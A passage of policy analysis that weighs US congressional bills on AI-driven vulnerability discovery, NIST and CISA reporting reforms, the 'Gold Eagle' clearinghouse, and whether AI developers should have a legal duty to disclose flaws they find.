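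Warner's bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), comes closest to the House members' first request. Section 5 would give NIST 180 days to evaluate the National Vulnerability Database and plan its reform because AI is finding so many more flaws. NIST would also start using AI to describe the flaws in the database. Within 30 days of enactment, NIST and CISA would begin asking companies, researchers and others whether existing reporting standards can handle the volume. If not, officials would begin updating those standards, including CISA's directive on federal agencies' own disclosure policies.

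Section 5 requires plans and reports, but it doesn't set a deadline for vendors to fix flaws or fund anyone to help. NIST would have 180 days after the review to report to Congress, and the bill sets no deadline for finishing the review. Even if the review took no time, the report could arrive seven months after the bill became law.

Another section covers flaws the government might want to keep secret. It would give the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to report on how many ordinary flaws AI had found, how those numbers affected the VEP, and whether faster discovery by others changes the case for disclosure. These are the right questions, but the report would go to the congressional intelligence committees and might never become public.

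The bill's firmest requirements concern AI models. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before releasing it. A developer that broke this rule would have a week to withdraw the model and provide access, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA would also run a test site where infrastructure operators and their suppliers could see how an unreleased model affected their systems. This could give defenders a short head start.

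Warner would create a voluntary system at NIST for reporting AI safety and security incidents. It would exempt submissions from public-records requests and preserve legal privilege. Unlike the 2015 act, the section creating this system wouldn't bar lawsuits over sharing or stop regulators from using what companies submit. It also wouldn't cover reports solely about ordinary software flaws.

The Great American AI Act has a similar focus on models. The Congressional Research Service describes the draft as a framework for transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier AI. Agencies could learn from the testing to expect many flaws, but somebody would still have to handle the reports.

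Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, who both signed the May letter, wrote the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have NIST convene a roundtable of AI companies and infrastructure operators to write voluntary standards for using AI in defense, MeriTalk reported. NIST would get 180 days to set up the roundtable and then a year to publish the standards, so infrastructure operators might wait 18 months for them. The bill would also produce standards against distillation.

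The four Homeland Security bills would strengthen parts of the system around disclosure, judging by ExecutiveGov's descriptions. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board at CISA to investigate major incidents and recommend improvements. The board could not punish anyone, which might make companies more willing to explain a failed embargo or a late patch. A similar government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, studied the Log4j flaw in 2022. The administration dismissed its members in January 2025 and didn't need Congress's permission, because the panel existed under an executive order rather than a statute of its own.

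The SECURE IT Act would put into law the Department of Homeland Security's existing responsibility for the IT industry, which CISA carries out. This would strengthen CISA's claim to work with software vendors but leave Gold Eagle with the Treasury. Vince Fong, another signer of the May letter, proposed the BRIDGE AI Act, which would create a pilot program to bring specialists to CISA from universities, laboratories and companies. If some of them checked vulnerability reports, they could reduce Gold Eagle's backlog more than another set of standards would.

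### Whether to write Gold Eagle into law

Supporters of a statute can point out that Gold Eagle has no known budget. A law could authorize a stated number of analysts and money for maintainers. But Congress authorizes programs and funds them separately, so a bill that authorizes $100 million provides none of it until Congress passes a spending bill. Lawmakers could also give the Treasury or CISA money for Gold Eagle without first writing a charter for it. A shortage of money is therefore a reason to fund the clearinghouse, but not necessarily to make it permanent.

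A statute would be harder to undo than an executive order. President Biden issued an order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Companies might hesitate to build reporting systems for Gold Eagle if the next president could close it by executive order. But a statute wouldn't guarantee stability. Congress let the 2015 act lapse twice, and CISA, which has existed by statute since 2018, lost about a third of its staff in little more than a year.

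The better reason for a statute is that it could bind the government. An administration could promise to send every valid report to the vendor and not to exploit the flaw first, but a later one could quietly drop that promise unless Congress made it law. Intelligence agencies would probably ask for exceptions, and a broad classified exception could make the rule nearly useless. An exception for flaws that an agency had already found on its own would be easier to justify, because the agency would not have learned of them from a company that trusted the government with its report.

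Congress could also require regular public figures on Gold Eagle's results. Lawmakers can already seek these numbers without a new statute, by holding hearings or asking the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to investigate. But the members' May letter has received no public answer, and an annual legal duty would be harder for officials to ignore than a letter.

One argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that Gold Eagle opened 42 days after the executive order, and legislation would almost certainly have taken longer. Johnson reported that Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December how effective a rule can be if it takes two or three years to write and the technology changes in the meantime. A rule may take even longer than that. In March 2022, Congress ordered CISA to write a rule on reporting major cyber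 incidents, and in 2025 the agency postponed the final version until May 2026.

Gold Eagle's early start also had a drawback, because companies had to decide whether to join before the administration had explained how it would protect their information. A short law could have set those protections and left the software, staffing and ranking methods to the agencies, so passing a law and moving quickly conflict less than Burlison's argument implies.

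Rules can also become outdated. If Congress had put the usual 90-day disclosure deadline into law in 2025, companies might have had trouble moving to the 30 days that Anthropic now gives vendors for serious flaws. But a 30-day limit would have been far too short for the PHP repair. Congress could avoid both problems by requiring CISA to publish a disclosure policy and review it every year, without setting a deadline in the statute.

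Trust is harder to judge. Voluntary programs let companies talk to agency engineers without worrying that every conversation will become evidence. But after the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, companies may not see cooperation as entirely voluntary. Legal limits on what the government can do with a report could make them more willing to send one. In *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026), Doc McConnell, head of policy at the security company Finite State, said the country had "placed a bet" on voluntary sharing and called short renewals of the 2015 act counterproductive. His view suggests that a voluntary system may need a permanent law to support it.

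### Who should have a duty to disclose

Calls for mandatory rules often combine several duties. At the December hearing, Morgan Plummer of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted Congress to require tests of powerful models before release, reports of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have outlined a SAFE AI Act with mandatory safety frameworks and civil penalties. As Johnson describes them, neither proposal would require an AI company to tell a software maker about a flaw.

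Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued at the hearing that agencies should use existing law more. He pointed out that people design the test environments and start the runs in which AI agents cause harm, so the law can hold those people to a standard of reasonable care. His argument is reasonable for cases where an agent breaks into someone's computer, but existing law is less helpful when a company finds a dangerous flaw and keeps quiet, because American law generally doesn't require the company to report it.

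A broad duty to report every flaw to the government would create other problems. In the earlier example, a coordination office that could handle only half its reports had a backlog of 1,000 after ten weeks. If a new law doubled the number of reports and the office hired nobody, the backlog would reach 3,000 over the same period. Some companies might also stop looking for flaws in other people's software, since any flaw they found would bring a legal duty and perhaps a fine.

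A duty to keep flaws secret until there is a patch would face a constitutional challenge. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The following year, another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, so the protection has limits. But a ban on publishing any unpatched flaw would be much broader than that order, and would stop researchers from warning people about products whose makers refuse to fix them.

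Requiring vendors to receive reports would be easier to defend. The Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act would make government contractors run disclosure programs, as federal agencies already have to. The House passed it by voice vote in March 2025, and a version was also in the House's defense bill that year, according to HackerOne (2025). HackerOne sells services for such programs, so it has a commercial interest in the bill. Even so, the requirement would cost contractors little compared with fixing software, and it would give finders somewhere to send a report. It would do less for the two volunteers, who aren't federal contractors and already read the reports they receive.

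Magaziner worried in June that an AI developer could find thousands of serious flaws and tell nobody. Congress could address this gap with a narrow duty on developers of the most capable models. After verifying a serious flaw in someone else's software, a developer would have to tell the maintainer within a set time, or tell a coordinator if it could not reach the maintainer. The developer would not have to send the government a copy of the report, so the law would not create another collection of unpatched flaws for spies to steal.

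A legal duty to report verified flaws would change little for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have policies of reporting the flaws they find. It would matter for a company that wanted to save money on checking, or to sell exploits instead of reporting the flaws. A company could evade the duty by never verifying what its model found, so the law would also need to cover findings that the company had good reason to believe were real. Maintainers would then receive more unconfirmed reports, which is one reason to fund people to check reports before passing the law.
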